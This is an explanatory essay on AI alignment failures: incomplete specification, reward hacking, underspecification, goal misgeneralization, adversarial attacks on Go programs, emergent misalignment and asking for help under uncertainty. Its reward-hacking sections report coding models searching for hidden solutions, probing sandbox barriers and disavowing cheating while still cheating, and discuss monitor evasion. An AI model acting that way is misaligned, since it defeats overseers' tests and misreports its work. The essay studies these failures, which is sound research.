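Lawyers and economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward with a contract. A complete contract would set out what each party must do in every circumstance, but people can rarely write one. They can't imagine everything that might happen, and drafting takes time and money. Some terms would be useless because no court could verify whether a party had met them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide when they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete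 contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of request and response.

Contracts can leave cases out and still work because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns money for each box she carries across a room. A vase later appears in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to reduce its reward for those actions. They don't think a fixed list of norms would be enough, because what a community condemns depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, a broken vase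 may not matter, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

Economists also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of paying teachers a fixed salary, rather than by test scores, so that they don't neglect skills the tests miss. This works only if teachers have other reasons to teach well. Halving the clinic system's reward for visits would change nothing, because a schedule with no follow-up would still score highest. A weaker reward for visits can help only if the system's objective also counts follow-up.

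### Whether understanding people's intentions is enough

The main objection to this account is that it describes machines that take their objectives literally, and current language models don't. A model asked to increase the number of visits at a clinic will probably point out that someone still has to follow up on test results. It has learned much of the knowledge that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to have from an enormous amount of text about promises, quarrels, laws and good manners. Developers also give models written principles, which the models can apply to cases the principles don't mention. Those who make this objection add that models usually act on what the person intended, as well as understanding it.

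This is a fair description of most everyday use, and it weakens the examples of the vase and the cauldron. It also applies to the clinic's arithmetic, since a model with a broad sense of what people value is less likely to give any of those things zero weight. If misunderstanding were the only problem, a model that understood its task should also have little tendency toward reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The classic example is a system that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The system had no concept of what people want from a race, and it scored points by circling through the same targets repeatedly without ever finishing.

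*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes language models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with a task's setup instead of solving the task. The same models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, and showed that they knew users would not approve. Language models have also exploited flawed objectives outside programming. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found this behavior in simple grid games for testing AI safety, which it converted to text.

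*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui had removed the solutions from the test machine and cut off its internet access, but nearly every model still searched for them. The models usually began with an honest attempt. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history for a later fix, and some then searched its hidden storage or the rest of the machine. These searches were rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest ones, so testing the models only on easy problems would have revealed little of this behavior.

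Some of these searches can be interpreted more charitably. A programmer who suspected that someone had already fixed a bug might well look for the fix, and Gui counts routine browsing of the project's history as honest work. Scanning the whole machine for hidden tests or probing the barriers that isolate it is harder to defend. Gui attributes the searches to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answers were accessible.

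*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why a model might understand a rule and still break it. Suppose a training task gives 10 points for success and deducts 20 if a monitor detects a violation. A model that follows the rules succeeds 40% of the time, so it earns 4 points on average. If breaking a rule raises its success rate to 90% and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the model averages 9 points from successes and loses 2 to penalties, for a net of 7. Training will then reinforce rule-breaking. On an easy task, where the model nearly always succeeds honestly, breaking the rule gains almost nothing and still risks the penalty. This would produce the pattern that Gui observed.

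In Baum's terms, such training favors models that treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. A better monitor can keep violations from earning reward, but further training may also make the model better at evading the monitor. Separate training in good behavior may not be enough, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one. It might then say it disapproves of cheating when asked but still cheat when a task gets hard, much as the models METR tested did.

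It is less clear how far such behaviour spreads. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless examples later exploited tasks where this required causing serious harm and evading oversight. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Qwen 3 models seemed not to generalise reward hacking from one problem to another, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. Training on a flawed reward therefore does not always produce reward hacking, and the result depends partly on the model.

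Developers also seem to be reducing reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan released a tracker that shows which models are most prone to it, and *Reward-Hacking* (2026) reports that some models cheat much less often than their competitors. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good evidence for a modified form of the objection, that understanding is not enough by itself but developers can train models to act on it more consistently.

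Even a model that always acted on its best understanding of what people wanted would meet cases where people had not decided what they wanted. The managers of the hospital with the antibiotic shortage had never considered what they owed to the two smaller hospitals nearby. One manager might say that their own patients come first, and another that they should share the remaining stock. From a written principle such as "be considerate of others", the agent could conclude that the smaller hospitals matter, but not how many days' supply to leave them. It could not infer that number from the managers' intentions either, because they had not formed any. The agent would have to recognize that the question was open and ask them.

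## Losing competence versus competently pursuing the wrong goal

Even a complete and correct specification would not determine what a system does in a new situation. The system learns from a limited set of examples, and many different behaviors can fit the training and test data equally well, a condition researchers call underspecification. Which one the system learns matters only in situations where they diverge. The system may then lose the skill to do its task, or it may keep the skill and use it for something its makers never wanted.

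### Fifty models with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier on the ImageNet photographs 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting values of the weights. They then ran stress tests on all 50 models, using images that included heavily distorted ImageNet photographs and the oddly posed household objects of ObjectNet.

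| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Distribution shift explains the fall in average scores. The growing spread indicates underspecification, and it was over twenty times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. A developer would have gained little by choosing the model with the best score on ordinary images, because that score barely predicted performance on distorted ones. A larger classifier trained on much more data was more accurate on every test, but its spread was still about twenty times larger on images with changed contrast than on ordinary ones.

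The same thing happened in models meant for practical use. Ten versions of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly the same calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) on four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

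### Why the data cannot choose

Training scores a model on its outputs for the training examples, so it cannot favor either of two behaviors that produce the same outputs on every example. The usual test can't tell the two apart either, because it uses examples that developers set aside from the same data.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Suppose the observed rate is 0.2. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The two forecasts are the same for weeks, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and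 the second with about 5%. More case counts from the early weeks would not show which forecast is right, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would, and epidemiologists do use outside knowledge of this kind.

A neural network has millions or billions of unknowns instead of two. Chance determines some of them, as the random seeds showed. The rest depend on inductive bias, which is the tendency of the model and its training method to reach some kinds of solution before others.

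D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw that the data cause in every model. In one study, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. The doctors may have based their judgments on more than the photograph, so the most accurate model on those data had to use the marks. Underspecification is more hopeful in one respect, because a model with the right behavior could score just as well as the others, but the developer needs further information to tell them apart.

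### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment. An agent here is a program that learns to take actions for reward, such as one that plays a video game. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it earns little reward but still acts capably, as if pursuing a different reward.

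To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ, which is the record of where it went and what it did:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over fixed rules d

A fixed rule matches each observation to an action, like a thermostat. The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. If reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The sums are impractical to compute in larger environments, so for their video games they looked for a plausible wrong goal that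 explained the behavior they saw.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, sought a definition that also covers systems trained without reward. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, gets it to do the task well. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended task but its behavior fits a different task instead.

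The two definitions differ on how to classify a system that heads for the wrong place because it cannot recognize the right one. Suppose a game-playing agent always found a coin in the same spot and never learned to recognize one anywhere else. When someone moves the coin, the agent runs skillfully to the old spot. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure unless a little tuning were enough to make the agent find the coin. The stricter test is useful for repairs, because a system that can already do the right thing probably needs less new training. But it makes the label depend on how much tuning counts as "a little", and Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional.

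Neither definition requires the system to want anything or to contain a written-out goal. The failures they describe also differ from those of incomplete specification, in which a system scores well on a bad objective, as the clinic's scheduling system did. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly, even though the objective may be good. The hospital agent that ordered blood thinners based on past use fits this description if a short reminder about the heart clinic's switch would have corrected it.

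### Coins, mazes and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

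"Run right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behavior, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It kept running through the wall in all 114 trials where it got that far. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses moves had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the critic had, so someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

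The training levels had varied widely in layout, so the agents learned to move well anywhere, but they didn't learn that the coin was the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it, because in those levels they lost points by running past it. More variation in the coin's position helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

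A little variation in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In another game, an agent looked for cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice was consistent with its training, which had never shown whether color or shape mattered.

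The keys-and-chests experiment used a maze in which each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Collecting keys had never earned reward directly, but because keys were scarce in training, gathering them had reliably led to reward.

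Shah and colleagues describe an agent that showed both kinds of failure. It had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully from one penalty to the next, although it could observe its own falling reward. It ended up far worse off than an agent that moved at random. Lost competence usually leaves a system doing nothing much, while competence in the service of a wrong goal can take it steadily toward bad results. (The comparison is less comforting where doing nothing is itself dangerous, as on a power grid.)

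Goal misgeneralization also occurs without reward training. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Researchers built most of these cases on purpose, as demonstrations, so they show that goal misgeneralization can happen but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, give little evidence of how often it does.

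### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker plays so badly that amateurs defeat it, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

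The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo loses these games because it misjudges a kind of position that it rarely encountered in games against itself, not because it has the wrong goal. Its training rewarded winning, and its play everywhere else on the board makes sense only as an attempt to win. This is a capability failure, but a much narrower one than that of the agent stuck at the top of its map.

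KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from ring positions. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one of the updated versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the same version searching 4,096 positions a move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses, each against newly trained attackers.

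| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (version of December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (version of May 2024) | A bigger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A stretched ring | 512 | 81% |
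| A different type of neural network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs stopped nearly all the attacks that the program had practiced against and made new ones harder to find. The stretched ring, for example, won only 4% of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the program seemed to learn each variety of ring separately, while a person who can defend against one can defend against them all.

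Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels mostly solved the problem. In the nine rounds of attack and repair, the Go program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, but that was not enough. One likely reason for the difference is that the CoinRun agent already had the skills it needed and only had to learn from the extra levels where to go. The Go program lacked a general way to judge rings and did not learn one from examples of particular rings. A wrong goal may therefore sometimes be easier to correct than a missing skill, at least when the developer knows what is wrong.

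These results came from a deliberate search for weaknesses. The attacker in the 2022 experiments used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness. The experiments show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that no ordinary opponent would reveal, though they do not suggest that a strong system will often encounter such a weakness by accident.

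### Emergent misalignment in language models

In 2025 researchers found that training a language model on one narrow task could change its answers to unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this effect emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer harmless questions by praising Nazi ideology, giving dangerous advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, up from none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%.

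Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention the examples seem to reveal. This resembles underspecification, because the 6,000 examples fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the much broader rule "be the kind of assistant that harms its users", and the two rules differ only outside coding.

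The training data need not look harmful to a person. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect by training on lists of numbers that a model wrote after being told to be evil. Numbers such as 666 came up often in those lists, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports misalignment after similar training even with 34 suspicious numbers filtered out.

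Emergent misalignment doesn't fit either category well. The models still write fluently, so they have not lost their competence in any obvious way. But a model that gives a malicious answer one time in five is not competently pursuing a goal either. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and they treat it as different in kind from goal misgeneralization. It also arose from training on bad examples, whereas the CoinRun agents received correct rewards throughout.

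Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is less uniform. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. If the training data fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, something in the models or the training method seems to push consistently toward the broader rule.

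*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment, which a few good examples at first seemed to cure almost immediately. But much of that cure depended on a difference in answer length in the training data. With lengths equalized, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. So the evidence for the effect is good, but claims about how lasting or reversible it is may depend on details of the data that nobody meant to test.

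### Whether capabilities generalize further than goals

Some AI safety researchers claim more broadly that capabilities generalize further than intended goals, so a capable system in a new situation is more likely to keep its skills than to keep pursuing the intended goal. The main argument is that feedback from the world corrects poor skills much more reliably than wrong goals. An agent that misjudges a jump falls into the pit whether it is heading for the coin or the wall, so training improves its jumping under either goal. Training corrects the goal only where pursuing the wrong one reduces reward, which never happened in the original CoinRun levels.

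Langosco and colleagues add that the conditions for goal misgeneralization are easy to meet. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some stand-in for the intended goal must correlate with it during training but separate from it later. Stand-ins are often easier to learn because they are simpler or provide more frequent feedback, as keys did. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

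The evidence does not support the claim as a general law. KataGo lost skill while its goal stayed the same, and D'Amour's image classifiers simply became worse at recognizing things. The CoinRun agents also learned only from pixels and points. A language model has already learned much about what people want, so the intended goal may be one of the easier ones for it to learn. Emergent misalignment weakens this argument, since models with all this knowledge became misaligned after training on a few thousand bad examples. We still lack a measured rate of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues suggest changing, one at a time, features that stayed constant during training and counting how many of the changes lead to a misgeneralized goal.

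A practical objection is that a badly wrong goal should also make a system bad at its job, and companies do not keep such systems. This is true of many of the known cases. Any user would notice a calculator that asks "What's 6?", and eight questions were enough to expose the models trained on insecure code. If a wrong goal causes visibly wrong behavior in one ordinary task in a hundred, the chance that it stays hidden through a thousand such tasks is about 1 in 23,000. Testing and commercial pressure should therefore remove most goals that are wrong in everyday situations.

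The goals that remain will be those that match the intended one in every situation the developers checked. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She liked to meet friends in restaurants, and the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she preferred. No amount of ordinary testing in 2019 would have revealed the difference. When she asked for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant tried to talk her into dinner at a restaurant. Its goal had matched hers only because restaurants were safe, a condition nobody had thought of, so the earlier match did not limit the harm once that changed.

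Contrary to another assumption behind the objection, a system can do good work while pursuing the wrong goal. In another of their hypothetical cases, a coding system has learned the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its code. As long as useful code is the best way to get clicks, the system writes useful code. A company that chose among systems by their performance might well choose this one, and would have no reason to complain until the system found an easier way to get clicks.

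## Noticing that a situation is new, and acting with caution

A developer who cannot find every hidden flaw can still try to build a system that notices unfamiliar situations and responds to them sensibly. These are separate abilities, and the hospital agent could have had one without the other. It might have noticed that the new blood thinner had no order history and still ordered almost none. Or it might have had a standing instruction to consult the chief pharmacist when in doubt, but not done so because it failed to recognize that the situation was new.

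### How a system can detect novelty

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is based on the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is below, say, 60%. Other detectors measure how much several models trained with different random seeds disagree, or how far an input lies from the training data.

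The developer usually sets the threshold on familiar data, for example so that 5% of familiar inputs raise an alarm. This fixes the rate of false alarms, but how many new inputs the detector catches depends on what those inputs are. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how probable an image was, using photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they had learned from.

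Plaut and his coauthors tested detectors on CoinRun, the game in which agents trained with the coin at the far right ignore a coin placed elsewhere. At every step the agent could carry on or hand control to a more competent mentor for the rest of the level. Detectors based on disagreement or distance did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did best, though only moderately well. The first was to ask when the agent had low confidence in its preferred move, and the second was to ask with a small fixed probability at every step. The second rule probably helped because an agent that has missed the coin tends to stay in the level longer, so it is more likely to ask eventually. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

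He suspects that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than detectors usually face. It alters few pixels, and it matters only because of what the designers wanted, which the detector has no information about.

Theoretical results also suggest that no detector will recognize every kind of new situation. If a detector stays silent on 95% of familiar inputs, it will also stay silent in a new situation made up entirely of inputs like those, however much the right action has changed. In 2021 Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved that no method is guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which kinds of novelty matter. The following year Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a system can't in general learn detection from familiar examples alone, for instance when familiar and new inputs overlap, but they found narrower conditions under which it can.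 A developer who chooses a detector therefore has to guess what kind of novelty will occur, which is reasonable when the change is a new camera or a new hospital but much less so when nobody has imagined the situation.

### Calibration and abstention

A system that can't tell whether a situation is new may still be able to tell that its answer is doubtful. A model has good calibration if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Its designer can then work out when it should abstain, which means declining to answer or act. Let p be the probability that an action is right, G the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. If abstaining is worth nothing either way, acting is worthwhile only when

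p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the system should act only when it is more than 90% confident. A system that reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right 80% of the time will act anyway, and on average each action will do as much net harm as one success does good.

Plaut and his coauthors measured calibration in 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated, but those trained further for chat were not, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. The chat models' confidence still helped to predict which answers were right, especially in more capable models. For example, a model that is 90% confident whenever it is right and 80% confident whenever it is wrong is poorly calibrated, but a cutoff at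 85% would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A developer can find such a cutoff using questions with known answers, but it may not work in a new situation. The eye-disease systems, for example, had nearly the same calibration on familiar cameras but differed on a new one.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose the hospital agent forecasts weekly demand for a drug, and its developer compares the forecasts with actual demand in 99 weeks not used in training. The developer sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 40 boxes. The agent then gives next week's forecast as a range of plus or minus 40 boxes. Next week's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors,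 so the chance that it falls within the range is at least 90%.

In general, with n such test cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

P(the truth lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which gets wider ranges, but it requires exchangeability. This means that every ordering of the 100 weeks was equally probable, so nothing sets the next week apart from the rest. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, and a seasonal pattern can too. When the heart clinic changes drugs, demand for the old blood thinner might fall by 300 boxes, but the agent would still offer a range 80 boxes wide and label it 90% certain.

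Even under exchangeability, the 90% is an average. The ranges could be right in every ordinary week and wrong in every week of a flu outbreak, as long as outbreaks made up less than a tenth of all weeks. Some later versions of the method widen the range after each miss, which helps if the first few misses do little harm.

### How well current models know what they do not know

Some of the most recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

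wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly on questions it doesn't answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, has the highest accuracy on the test, and its published scores imply a rate of about 57%.

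A model can have a high rate without giving many wrong answers, because the more it knows, the less often it needs to guess. The table shows four models whose rounded scores from the firm allow a comparison. The approximate figures are calculated from the others.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Correct answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
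| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Someone with ordinary questions might well prefer Fable, which answers far more of them correctly than Argon. But the last column matters more in an unfamiliar situation, where a system is more likely to be near the limits of what it knows.

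These rates depend heavily on training and settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort but 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. So a developer can make a model guess much less without making it less knowledgeable, although GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed somewhat more. Models have also improved on the firm's net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Fable now scores 67 on a version that omits questions that had become too easy.

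The choice of test matters too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the company's own measure, and that OpenAI soon revised the figure to 2%.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, attribute some of the guessing to how most benchmarks are scored. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, guessing raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 10% chance of being right, and a developer who trains for high scores will reinforce guessing. Under their net score, guessing helps only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

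A factual question makes clear what the model needs to know. The hospital agent faced a harder version of the problem during the antibiotic shortage, because nobody asked it whether other hospitals needed the drug.

### Plaut's case for asking

Plaut uses the example of a vase beside a coffee machine to argue that training data may not determine the right action. He concludes that no reward function fixed in advance, whether people write it or the system learns it, can specify the right action in every case. Constant supervision would supply the missing information, but people are too few and too slow to check every action, and an AI supervisor might misgeneralize as well. He therefore wants the system to recognize when it is uncertain and ask for help. Until help arrives, it should do nothing or follow some other fallback.

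Plaut's practical advice holds even if the reward function rewards the robot for doing whatever its owner wants. Such a function would be correct in every case, but the robot would still have to find out what the owner wants done with a chipped mug, and asking is often the easiest way.

A misaligned system might hide its uncertainty to avoid being stopped. Plaut accepts this and says his method is not meant to catch such a system after release. He wants developers to use it during training, to produce a system that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask. This may not work if the system is already confident in a wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents were.

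An agent can stop when it has nobody to ask. Plaut and his coauthors tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. Another language model rated each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. More specific instructions, which required them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. This is a large benefit for a paragraph of text. But the experiment did not include a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

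### A proof that asking can prevent catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

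The agent never observes how risky an action was, and it can't learn by trial and error because a single error may be irreversible. The aim is for its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of situations in which it asks the mentor for help falls toward zero.

To make this possible, the paper assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, which it calls local generalization. Specifically, if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L × (distance between x and x′), where L is a constant.

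Their first theorem shows that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest. If L is 1, no single wrong guess has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

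The second result is positive, but it requires the mentor's behavior to belong to a known family of policies simple enough to learn. Formally, the family must have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner. Finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on complexity, is enough if the adversary cannot concentrate the situations too narrowly. The agent sometimes asks the mentor at random, to learn which policies in the family match the mentor's behavior. At other times it picks a policy that has matched well so far, and asks only if it has not seen the mentor take the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

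With this method, both the gap in safety and the share of situations in which the agent asks a question go to zero, but possibly very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of questions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ T^(1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of situations. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many situations when n is 1, and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. A real agent might do much better than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that questions will become rare within a useful time.

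The theorem also assumes a mentor who always answers before the agent has to act. It guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so the mentor must almost always be safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

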